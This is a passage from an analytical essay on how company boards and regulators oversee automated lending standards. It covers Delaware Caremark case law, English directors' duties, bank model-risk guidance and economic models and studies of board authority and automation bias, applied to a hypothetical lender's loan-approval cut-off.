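The shareholders had found dozens of supposed red flags in the board's papers, including reports of defective parts, inexperienced workers and poor recordkeeping. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 95 pages of the complaint were about routine reports. Zurn thought that holding such reports against the directors would turn a good practice into evidence of disloyalty. This reasoning is sound, because directors who could lose a lawsuit over reports they had read would be safer receiving fewer of them. The law firm Debevoise concludes in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark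 Claims* (2026) that a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, that directors must have consciously ignored it, and that it must be closely related to the harm.

The board seems to have had some influence. It authorised $100 million for the struggling supplier that had made the faulty fuselage, and it agreed to slow production for the sake of quality. But the workers who removed the bolts did not record it, and nobody inspected the finished job, so the directors could not have learned from a report compiled from the factory's records that the bolts were missing. After the blowout, regulators identified 97 alleged cases of noncompliance. The court did not need to decide whether better oversight would have prevented them, because directors who act in good faith are not liable for ineffective oversight.

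Directors are still at risk when they rely on managers to choose what to report. The bankruptcy administrator of Teligent, a drug company, sued its former directors and officers over breaches of drug safety rules, and in September 2025 the Court of Chancery let the main claim against the directors proceed. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* explains that a system that lets managers decide whether and when to report on compliance does not meet even the minimum standard. But the court dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags, partly because nobody had fully explained to them how serious the warnings were.

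Officers also have an oversight duty. In a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware courts held in 2023 that this duty depends on the officer's job. A chief executive must oversee the whole company, while the head of one function mainly has to oversee that function. At Teligent, claims proceeded against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who were responsible for compliance with drug rules, but not against the chief financial officer. The lender's chief credit officer would have to make a good-faith effort to learn whether the lending system was breaking the law, and to report serious problems to the board.

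### Why a lending cut-off is hard to challenge

An aircraft manufacturer must follow safety regulations, but no law requires the lender to refuse applicants whose default probability is above 8%. Zurn distinguishes the business risk a company chooses to run from its compliance with the law. Directors have wide discretion over business risk but no discretion to break the law. The opinion quotes a judge's 2022 statement that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though that judge could imagine an extreme case that would.

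In 2009, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim by Citigroup shareholders, who accused the bank's directors of ignoring signs of trouble in the market for risky mortgages. The court reasoned that judging in hindsight whether directors had taken too much risk would undermine their freedom to make business decisions.

Most of the faults described so far in the lender's standard would count as business problems rather than legal violations. If the directors never noticed that lower profits on good loans had made 8% too high, they would have overseen the company poorly, but shareholders would have little chance of winning a *Caremark* claim. The directors would face a greater risk of liability if the system broke discrimination law. A *Caremark* claim is therefore most useful where a statute or regulation limits the board's choice of standard.

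### Oversight claims about AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI by 14 May 2026. A later Law360 article by Akerman lawyers, *Operational AI Washing*, also reported no final decision. Boards therefore have to work from *Caremark* cases involving ice cream, aircraft and drugs. A claim will be even harder to prove when software filters the warnings that reach directors, because they can't consciously ignore an alert they never received.

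Kahl argues that Delaware law already limits what a board can leave to automated systems. Directors may delegate operations, but not responsibility for "the criteria by which corporate action is framed, prioritized, and supervised". He derives this limit from section 141(a) and *Grimes*, and suggests that *Caremark* suits may become the main way AI governance reaches the courts.

For the lender, these criteria would include the objective, the exclusions and probably the cut-off. Kahl's argument is strongest where a board has lost the right to change them, as in the five-year contract with the vendor, and weaker where the board has the right but never uses it. A board that approves a policy of "prudent lending" each year, and could order a new cut-off at any time, has kept its responsibility in the sense of *Grimes*, even if no director knows the 8% figure. *Grimes* also concerned a chief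 executive's employment contract, which the court upheld. Kahl's argument is a reasonable extension of Delaware law, but no court has yet required directors to choose the criteria themselves.

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, start from the business judgement rule, under which a court does not second-guess informed directors who act in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if their decision turns out badly. *Ownership and Trust* describes this as an exchange in which directors are expected to own their decisions fully and in return have their judgement trusted. Montagnani and Passador argue that the exchange fails if directors merely accept what a system produces, because the court would then be deferring to a judgement that nobody on the board had made.

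They call this failure "epistemic abdication". A board commits it by accepting a vendor's assurances, or by never asking what a system optimises and where it goes wrong. Complete paperwork does not excuse the board, and they worry that the documents required by the European Union's AI Act could become a substitute for thinking. The lender's directors would meet the test if they had compared the three cut-offs, asked how the software treats missing incomes and understood the answers. Signing a 200-page validation report that none of them had discussed would not be enough.

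The evidence from case law concerns human advisers. In 2011, for example, Delaware's Court of Chancery faulted the directors of Del Monte Foods for failing to question advisers who had a conflict of interest. The dispute arose from the sale of the company, and Delaware courts examine directors' conduct more strictly than usual in such sales. A vendor that earned a fee for every approved loan would have a similar conflict, because it would earn more from a higher cut-off. But a vendor on a flat fee can be wrong without having a conflict, and the cases about advisers offer less guidance on that situation.

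Delaware judges answer both arguments by saying that they assess directors' good faith and leave the quality of the decision to the board. After a recession, a judge would know that an 8% cut-off had been too high, but the directors did not know this when they chose it. If directors had to pay for such mistakes, they would be tempted to copy a competitor's cut-off, which is easy to defend in court, even if they believed another would be better. Judges also have no special ability to decide how many good loans a lender should give up to avoid one default.

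This answer is convincing for directors who considered 6% and 8% and chose badly, but less so for directors who never knew they had a choice, because they made no judgement for the court to protect. Even so, shareholders would have to prove that those directors stayed ignorant in bad faith. Montagnani and Passador present their argument as an interpretation of existing duties, but without a ruling that applies it to AI, it is better evidence of what courts could require than of what they do require.

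### English directors' duties

*Where Is the Care in Caremark* (2025) examines how the law holds directors responsible for power they have delegated. It distinguishes subjective tests, which depend on what the directors honestly believed, from objective tests, which depend on what a reasonable director would have done. *Caremark* relies mainly on subjective tests, while English law makes more use of objective ones.

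Under section 174 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must show the care, skill and diligence reasonably expected of someone in their position. A director with special expertise must meet a higher standard. Unlike a Delaware company, a UK company can't excuse its directors in advance from liability for carelessness. Section 173 also requires directors to exercise independent judgement.

The English courts applied the idea of reasonable competence to delegation after a trader in Singapore lost £827 million and caused the London bank Barings to collapse in 1995. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the High Court disqualified three of the group's former directors from running companies because of serious incompetence, without finding them dishonest. The judge held that directors may delegate, but must keep supervising the people they delegate to and maintain enough knowledge of the business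 to do so.

An English court could therefore ask whether a reasonable director of a lender would have known its cut-off, a question that a Delaware court would usually avoid. However, shareholders need the court's permission to sue on the company's behalf, and such suits are uncommon. *Barings* was a disqualification case that the government brought after the bank had failed.

Section 172 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, and to have regard to matters such as employees, customers and the community. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* treats the duty to act in the company's best interests as flexible enough to cover the adoption of AI, but notes that the duty is rarely enforced. Montagnani and Passador apply section 172 to a system's objective. If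 an AI tool accounts only for the return to shareholders, directors who follow it may be neglecting matters that the law requires them to consider.

That rule would be useful for the lender, whose cut-off counts only its own money. But section 172 requires directors to consider other people's interests without specifying how much weight to give them. Directors who discussed the 9,300 people in good faith and kept a profit-only objective would probably have complied. A board that had never asked what its system was optimising could still be in breach, because its directors could hardly claim to have considered the interests the objective left out.

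### What bank supervisors ask of boards

Supervisors can question a bank's directors before anything has gone wrong, and can criticise them without proving bad faith. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that made directors ultimately responsible for their bank's approach to model risk. They had to keep that risk within their tolerance. The board or its delegates were supposed to approve the bank's policies on models and review them every year.

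JPMorgan's investment office adopted the model that halved its reported risk nine months after the 2011 guidance was issued. The guidance was also in force throughout the five years in which Silicon Valley Bank broke its limits. Although it assigned responsibility to directors, it did not stop one bank from changing its measurements or the other from breaking its limits. It may still have prevented other failures, but nobody can count those.

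OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the replacement guidance in April and withdrew both the 2011 guidance and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. The new guidance sets out no duties for boards. It keeps the idea of effective challenge by experts with the independence and standing to get a model changed, but lets each bank decide whether those experts ever report to a director. It describes an inventory of models as common practice but does not require one. It also treats the rigour of a validation as more important than where the validators sit in the organisation, although the case of JPMorgan's reviewers shows that people with sound objections may need the power to delay a model.

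The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance. According to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's version, they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Examiners would then have to explain why the practice was unsafe, rather than simply point to a missing annual review. This is reasonable if the annual reviews had become a formality, but examiners also lose an easy question to put to a board.

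The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the lender were a bank and its loans averaged $8,000, it would lend less than $1 billion a year, so the guidance would probably not concern it. The OCC says the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic AI that the guidance leaves out, which could lead to further guidance.

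Supervisory statement SS1/23 from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which took effect in May 2024, covers banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The authority expects the board to approve a framework for managing model risk, set the bank's appetite for that risk and receive regular reports on whether the bank is within it. Directors should also understand the limitations of the most important models and challenge their outputs. A named senior manager has overall responsibility for the framework. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that sorts complaints.

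In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued principles for financial firms that use AI and data analytics. Under the principles, an "appropriate internal authority" approves the use of AI in decisions, and the firm makes its board aware of that use. A manager could therefore approve the use and only inform the board. In November 2025, the regulator proposed guidelines that would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. The guidelines would apply to generative AI and AI agents.

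The EU comes closest to requiring directors to approve a standard. Under its capital rules, a bank that uses its own credit ratings to calculate capital must have its management body, or a committee of it, approve all material aspects of the rating process. The members must understand the rating systems in general and the reports about them in detail. The European Banking Authority's loan guidelines also expect the management body to understand the limits of any automated technology used to grant credit. However, a rating estimates how likely a borrower is to default, so directors could approve every material part of the rating process and still let the credit department set the cut-off for granting loans.

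| | What the board does | Legal force | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2011 | Takes ultimate responsibility, and approves policies itself or through delegates | Guidance, now withdrawn | Not mentioned |
| US guidance of 2026 | Nothing specified | Guidance, with no criticism for departing from it alone | Excluded |
| UK statement SS1/23 | Approves the framework, sets the risk appetite and challenges important models | Supervisory expectations | Covered if it meets the definition of a model |
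| Singapore's 2025 proposal | Oversees AI risk with senior management | Proposed guidelines | Included |
| EU capital rules | Approves material aspects of credit ratings, itself or through a committee | Binding regulation | Not mentioned |

The EU's AI Act, which applies to more than banks, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once the rules for such systems apply, a lender will have to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. As Montagnani and Passador point out, the act does not directly regulate boards. The lender could comply by giving the task to a manager in the credit department.

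### How a board can comply without having influence

In Delaware, a board with formal oversight procedures can have a better legal defence than a board that has changed the standard its system applies. Suppose two lenders had both broken discrimination law. The board with the better defence would be the one with a risk committee, a quarterly agenda item on AI and a procedure for escalating complaints. Its directors read the reports and ask questions, but the credit department sets the cut-off and has never changed it in response to a director's question. The other board has no committee and keeps thin minutes, but its directors spent one long meeting on the table of cut-offs, voted for 6% and checked a month later that the system had changed.

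Courts look for evidence of effort, which committees, agendas and minutes provide. Debevoise advises boards to assign responsibility for the most important risks, maintain procedures for escalating and fixing problems, and record their engagement as it happens. A board that wants real influence needs most of these things too, but its record of engagement can be complete without including any decision that changed what the company did.

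A *Caremark* claim for failed oversight belongs to the company, so it requires a loss to the company. If the lender's cut-off is too low, the main harm falls on people who were refused loans they would have repaid, and they can't bring such a claim. Bank supervisors are also unlikely to object, because they are mainly concerned with the bank's safety, and a lender that refuses too many people is usually safe.

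US law gives refused applicants the right to be told the lender's main reasons, if they ask, and to sue for discrimination. Neither right helps an applicant with a 7% chance of default if the lender refuses everyone whose chance is above 6%.

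## How to tell real oversight from nominal oversight

A board can have full legal power over a decision standard and still approve whatever managers propose, because the directors know too little to choose anything else. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this problem for any superior who relies on a better-informed subordinate, with a board and its management as an example. Their model shows how a board's control depends on what it knows, and why supervising managers more closely sometimes leaves the board worse off.

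### Who decides when the board lacks information

Suppose the hypothetical lender is looking for a better lending standard. It has several options that look alike at first, but some would lose a lot of money. The board has probability *E* of learning what every option is worth, and management has probability *e*. If the board knows, it chooses the option it likes best. If only management knows, the board accepts management's proposal, because guessing could lose a lot of money. If neither knows, the lender keeps its old standard.

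Management's choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the board is informed and *e* is the probability that management is. If management is informed 90% of the time and the board 10%, this is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the board is informed half the time instead, it falls to 45%.

How much this matters depends on how far the board's aims differ from management's. Let the board's favourite option be worth 1 to the board, and management's favourite be worth α to the board. The board's expected gain, before subtracting the cost of the directors' time, is then *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α.

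If the manager's chance of being informed, *e*, stays fixed, a better-informed board always gains. But Aghion and Tirole point out that managers have less reason to look for good options if the board will probably choose something else. Suppose the manager's cost of effort is proportional to the square of *e*, and *e* is 0.9 when the board's chance of being informed, *E*, is 0.1. Then *e* always equals 1 − *E*, so it falls to 0.5 when *E* rises to 0.5.

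| | Board chooses | Management chooses | No change | Board's gain if α = 0.8 | Board's gain if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 0.748 | 0.505 |
| *E* = 0.5, *e* stays at 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.860 | 0.725 |
| *E* = 0.5, *e* falls to 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.700 | 0.625 |

Closer supervision is worthwhile when α is 0.5, but when α is 0.8 the board loses more in ideas than it gains in control. The two effects balance at about 0.71. The exact figures depend on my assumed cost of effort, and the evidence in the original paper is mostly anecdotes about large companies, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

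Closer checks reduce managers' initiative only when managers are supposed to find something new. In economists' monitoring models, both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and closer checks improve behaviour. The lender's board can therefore check as often as it likes whether the cut-off has stayed between 7% and 9%. It should be more careful about redoing the credit department's search for better data.

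Directors who know little can still guard against a change for the worse by refusing to approve anything until management shows, with evidence they can verify, that its proposal is no worse than the old standard.

### What real oversight requires

The board needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the managers it oversees. In the model, managers gain from informing the board only if the board's favourite option would give them more than a certain share of what they would get from their own favourite. That share rises with how well informed the managers are, so the best-informed managers have the most reason to keep quiet, unless their aims are very close to the board's. JPMorgan's directors, for instance, heard nothing about the breaches from the managers who attended their committee.

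Directors can't make much use of information they can't interpret or don't have time to read. Silicon Valley Bank's directors, for example, lacked experience with large banks. Managers partly control how much time directors have, and a superior who expects an opportunity to disappear soon will investigate less and may approve a proposal without checking it. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a late proposal may be a sign that the superior would dislike it. They also find that splitting the benefits of a decision among several owners can reduce each owner's incentive to investigate. Similarly, ten directors may each assume that somebody else has read the validation report.

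An informed board in the model knows all the options, but real boards often see only one. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examines minutes from 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The boards received only one option for 99% of the issues they discussed, and they disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time. But in 63% of meetings, directors asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's position at least once. Companies with a large state shareholder may be unusual, but the figures show that directors can be active and still rarely see the options management has rejected.

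The board must also be able to refuse a proposal or stop a system at a cost it would accept. If reversing a decision is expensive, as with the vendor's $5 million fee for changing the cut-off, directors will reverse it only when the harm from leaving it in place outweighs the expense.

Finally, somebody has to check that the board's decision took effect, which the model assumes. If the lender's board knew enough to choose half the time, but only 60% of its decisions reached the software, it would determine the standard 30% of the time.

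The "effective challenge" described in US bank guidance is largely similar, but it applies to the people who test models, and their findings may never reach a director.

### Evidence an outsider could ask for

A regulator or shareholder who wanted to know whether a board met these conditions could ask for the following records.

| Condition | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Reports that reached directors directly, and the hours between each breach and the notice to the board | The clock may start only when a manager agrees that there was a breach |
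| Competence and time | Minutes, directors' questions and the results of tests with planted errors | Careful editing can improve minutes, and tests cover only the errors that somebody thought to plant |
| Sight of the alternatives | Board papers showing the options that management rejected | Management can add two bad options to make its favourite look good |
| Power to refuse or stop | Refused, withdrawn and amended proposals | Managers can pad a proposal so that directors have something to cut |
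| Follow-up | System logs from before and after a vote | The cut-off may change while exceptions or a new model undo the effect |

Refusals are the easiest of these signs to count but among the hardest to interpret. Suppose management makes a proposal for 90% of decisions, and the board would disagree with one in five proposals if it knew enough. A board that knows enough half the time should overrule management on 9% of decisions (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2), and one that knows enough a tenth of the time should do so on 1.8%. With 20 decisions a year, the better-informed board has about a 15% chance of going a year without a refusal, and the less-informed board has about a 70% chance. Over three years, those chances fall to 0.3% and 34%, so a long record without refusals looks like strong evidence of a passive board.

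But this calculation assumes that managers propose what they want whether or not the board will accept it. Aghion and Tirole warn that anybody who counts overrulings must correct for self-censorship. A board may also have little to refuse because its managers share its aims. To distinguish these boards from passive ones, an outsider could compare early drafts with final proposals and ask managers why they changed them. An email in which a manager drops a 10% cut-off because the risk committee "won't accept it without repayment data" would be better evidence of real oversight than a refusal that management had expected.

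A board may also choose to overrule managers only on important matters, to encourage initiative on the rest. Its voting record may look like that of a board that approves everything out of ignorance, but the two should differ in which matters they leave alone. If the lender's directors question the cut-off closely but accept the credit department's choice of software, they are probably saving their influence for important decisions.

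Tests with planted errors measure attention more directly. The risk committee's chair could ask internal auditors to swap two default rates in a draft report, see whether the other members notice, and correct the report before any vote. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct evaluation. But a board can't run many of these tests, so the results depend heavily on chance. With three tests a year, a committee that catches half of all planted errors has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three and the same chance of missing all three.

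Bank supervisors can demand most of these records, but shareholders usually have to rely on what companies publish. Glass Lewis' *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) examined disclosures in the 2025 proxy filings of S&P 100 companies, the documents shareholders receive before they vote. Meta, for example, disclosed that its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversees AI. EY reports that investors want more detail, including how management reports to the board, how directors use outside experts and exactly what "technology" experience they have. Even complete answers would mostly describe how oversight is set up, and SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks have the same limitation. An investor would learn more from one example of a threshold the committee had changed.

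### What directors report about their own boards

Surveys suggest that boards discuss AI much more often than they arrange to measure it. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, 62% of 146 respondents said their full board had set aside time to discuss AI. Only 27% had written AI oversight into committee charters, and 23% had conducted an audit to find out where the company was using AI. Just nine respondents (6%) had established metrics for management's reports, and the same number had set up a technology committee to oversee AI.

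The list of activities did not include changing or rejecting a system, so a board could have done everything on it without influencing a standard. The sample of 146 is also small, and directors who answer a survey on governance may be more interested in the subject than other directors. If they are, the low figure for metrics is more worrying.

A year later, PwC surveyed a larger group, 599 directors of US listed companies, and found a similar gap in the information directors receive. According to OKdiario's Spanish report on the survey, *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, 46% rated the information on their company's AI strategy as good or excellent. But 82% said that metrics connecting AI's results and risks to business performance were fair or poor, or that they received none.

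In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 71% of directors said their board needed stronger AI skills. Yet only 27% considered specialised expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, very important when choosing a new director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture. A candidate can have both, but a board that mainly looks for people who fit in may have trouble finding a director who will keep asking how the vendor treats missing incomes.

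In the same survey, 81% of respondents thought their board could challenge management more effectively on strategy. OKdiario reports that the suggested improvements included clearer metrics and an analysis of alternatives and their trade-offs. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) similarly concludes that many boards may need to spend less effort confirming that management has carried out its strategy and more effort assessing whether the strategy still fits.

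More frequent board discussion of AI is weak evidence of better oversight. *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), a survey of 772 board members by Protiviti, a consultancy that sells advice on this subject, found that organisations whose boards regularly discussed AI reported higher returns on it. Regular discussion may have helped, but it's at least as plausible that boards talk more about AI when it is going well, or that companies with larger AI budgets have more to discuss and more to gain.

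### Do expert directors and risk committees change outcomes?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of risk management at US bank holding companies. It combined the standing and relative pay of the chief risk officer with features of the board's risk committee, such as its experience. Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. Over 1995–2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

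The index can't separate the committee's effect from the officer's. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, looked at the reporting line separately. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher stock returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most standard measures of good governance had either no significant relationship with performance or a negative one.

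In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it. They interpret this as experts supporting greater risk-taking. Shareholders might have wanted that risk, since they keep the profits in good years while creditors and the deposit insurer bear part of the losses in bad ones.

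None of these studies assigned directors or reporting lines at random. A cautious bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is cautious, and a bank that plans to trade complicated securities may recruit directors who understand them. Still, the results fit the model, in which expertise raises the chance that the board can make its own choice but doesn't tend to make that choice more careful. At the lender, an expert in credit scoring could help the directors understand a 10% cut-off and then persuade them to adopt it.

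### Experiments on people who approve recommendations

Researchers have studied more closely how individuals respond to machine advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave participants a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the computer did not flag an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. Some participants also followed the computer's wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

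*Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the standard terms "error of omission" for missing a problem that a machine did not flag and "error of commission" for following its incorrect advice. A director makes the first by assuming all is well because the dashboard shows no warnings, and the second by approving a bad cut-off because the model recommended it.

Similar mistakes occur outside flight simulators. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a model's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. In another study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Reviewers can also defer too little. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back towards their old habits. Whether this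 was a failure depends on whether the judges' reasons were better than the tool's, and counting how often they disagreed with it can't establish that.

A board could use some of the remedies. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on a recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. The lender's directors could each write down how many good loans they would give up to avoid one default before they open the paper that recommends an 8% cut-off. An answer of 15 implies a cut-off of about 6.3%, so a director who wrote that would have to explain a vote for 8%. Explanations from the system are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

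Time to check also matters, at least for software. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in financial briefs and gave an AI reviewer a limited number of lookups in the companies' accounts. With 25 faulty drafts at each limit, the reviewer caught none with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. This shows that a reviewer can fail because it has too few lookups, even if it can recognise every error it looks up, but it isn't evidence of how well people review.

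### From individual reviewers to boards

Unlike a participant in a flight-simulator experiment, who has seconds to respond to a machine, a board has days to read a proposal from managers it knows, and its members can question those managers and one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Error rates from laboratory experiments therefore cannot be applied to boards.

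*Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who judged answers with help from an AI that they knew was usually but not always right, and found that giving them useful assistance was not straightforward. The mechanism applies to boards better than the numbers do. Directors of a well-run company are in a similar position because their managers are usually right too, so checking usually seems wasteful and directors tend to start from a recommended figure, such as 8%.

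Having several directors helps if they look at different things. Suppose each of ten directors has a 20% chance of noticing an error. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice it 89% of the time. If each reads less carefully because they rely on the others, and their individual chance falls to 5%, the chance that at least one notices falls to 40%. If all ten read a summary that leaves out the relevant figure, the chance is close to zero however attentive they are. A board could improve its odds with less effort by sending one director the analyst's full report than by asking all ten to read the summary again.

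### Can part-time directors do this?

There is a serious case that they can't. Jørgensen and Heide (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, describe directors as part-time overseers who meet periodically and rely heavily on the information that others present to them. In PwC's *Board effectiveness*, a 2026 survey of more than 500 executives, 47% thought that their board had directors who served on too many boards, and only 41% rated the board as excellent or good. (Executives may have their own reasons to dislike a demanding board.)

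If the lender's board holds seven six-hour meetings a year, it has 42 hours for all its business. If it spends 5% of that time on lending standards, the directors have about two hours a year to compare cut-offs, review overrides, follow up alarms and consider every change to the model. Managers spend thousands of hours on the same subjects. A sceptic could also argue that nominal oversight is worse than none, because regulators and customers may believe that somebody independent is checking.

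In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best size for an organisation always leaves the superior with too much to supervise, because an overloaded superior can't interfere much and subordinates therefore show more initiative. This is some comfort for a board whose managers share its aims, but much less for the lender's board, whose chief credit officer gets a bigger bonus when lending grows.

Specialist committees are the most practical way to address a board's lack of time and expertise. A risk committee that met eight times a year for three hours could spend a full working day on lending standards and still have most of its time left. Its members could also learn enough to recognise a bad paper. But the other directors would then depend on the committee much as the board depended on management, so the committee should bring them the choices that involve a value judgement, along with the alternatives.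 The committee also needs sources outside the credit department, because extra time alone won't correct one-sided information.

The board can also hire its own advisers. A statistician who spent three days a year rerunning the lender's figures could make directors more likely to spot a weak proposal. This would cost much less than the $430,000 a year that the lender would lose by keeping 8% after its profit per loan fell. The directors should choose the adviser and set the fee, because an adviser who hopes for other work from management has a reason to agree with management.

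External auditors can confirm that the system applied the cut-off the board approved and that reported defaults match the accounts. They need a stated criterion to test against, so they can check whether the lender followed an 8% rule but not whether 8% gives the right weight to the people it refuses. Audit helps most with follow-up and independent information, but does little to show directors the alternatives.

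Jørgensen and Heide argue that AI is beginning to narrow the information gap by letting directors analyse and question more material. This could help if the tool had access to the lender's raw repayment records. A tool that only summarised the board papers would also miss anything management had left out, and directors might trust the summary too much. In PwC's survey of directors, 35% named overreliance on AI outputs, and the resulting weaker human judgement, among their main concerns about AI.

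Part-time directors can't oversee everything an automated system does, as sceptics argue. That argument is weaker against a board that chooses two or three standards with large effects and pays for independent work on them. Although a board can't supervise a credit department in two hours, it can choose between credit standards of 6%, 8% and 10% in that time if someone reliable has prepared the comparison.

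### Applying the conditions to the lender

The lender could meet all of the conditions for its cut-off with arrangements it already has or could easily add. The risk analyst sends alarms directly to the committee chair, and the accounts department supplies the repayment records. The directors see three cut-offs with current profit and default figures, and their own statistician can explain where the estimates are weak. They have reserved the right to move the cut-off outside the 7–9% range, and the vendor's contract must let them do so without a large fee.

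Suppose a board votes to lower the maximum predicted default probability for loan approval from 8% to 6%. About 830 applicants a month fall between those limits, and the system should now refuse them. A month later, an auditor from outside the credit department can check how many still received loans. If 800 of them did, as exceptions, the vote has changed almost nothing.

The auditor should also run the new applications through the old model, because a new model or a new definition of default could let the same people pass the lower cut-off.

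Oversight of one part of a standard doesn't extend to the others. Even a board with real oversight of the cut-off has only nominal oversight of how the vendor's software treats missing incomes if no one has told it how that setting works.
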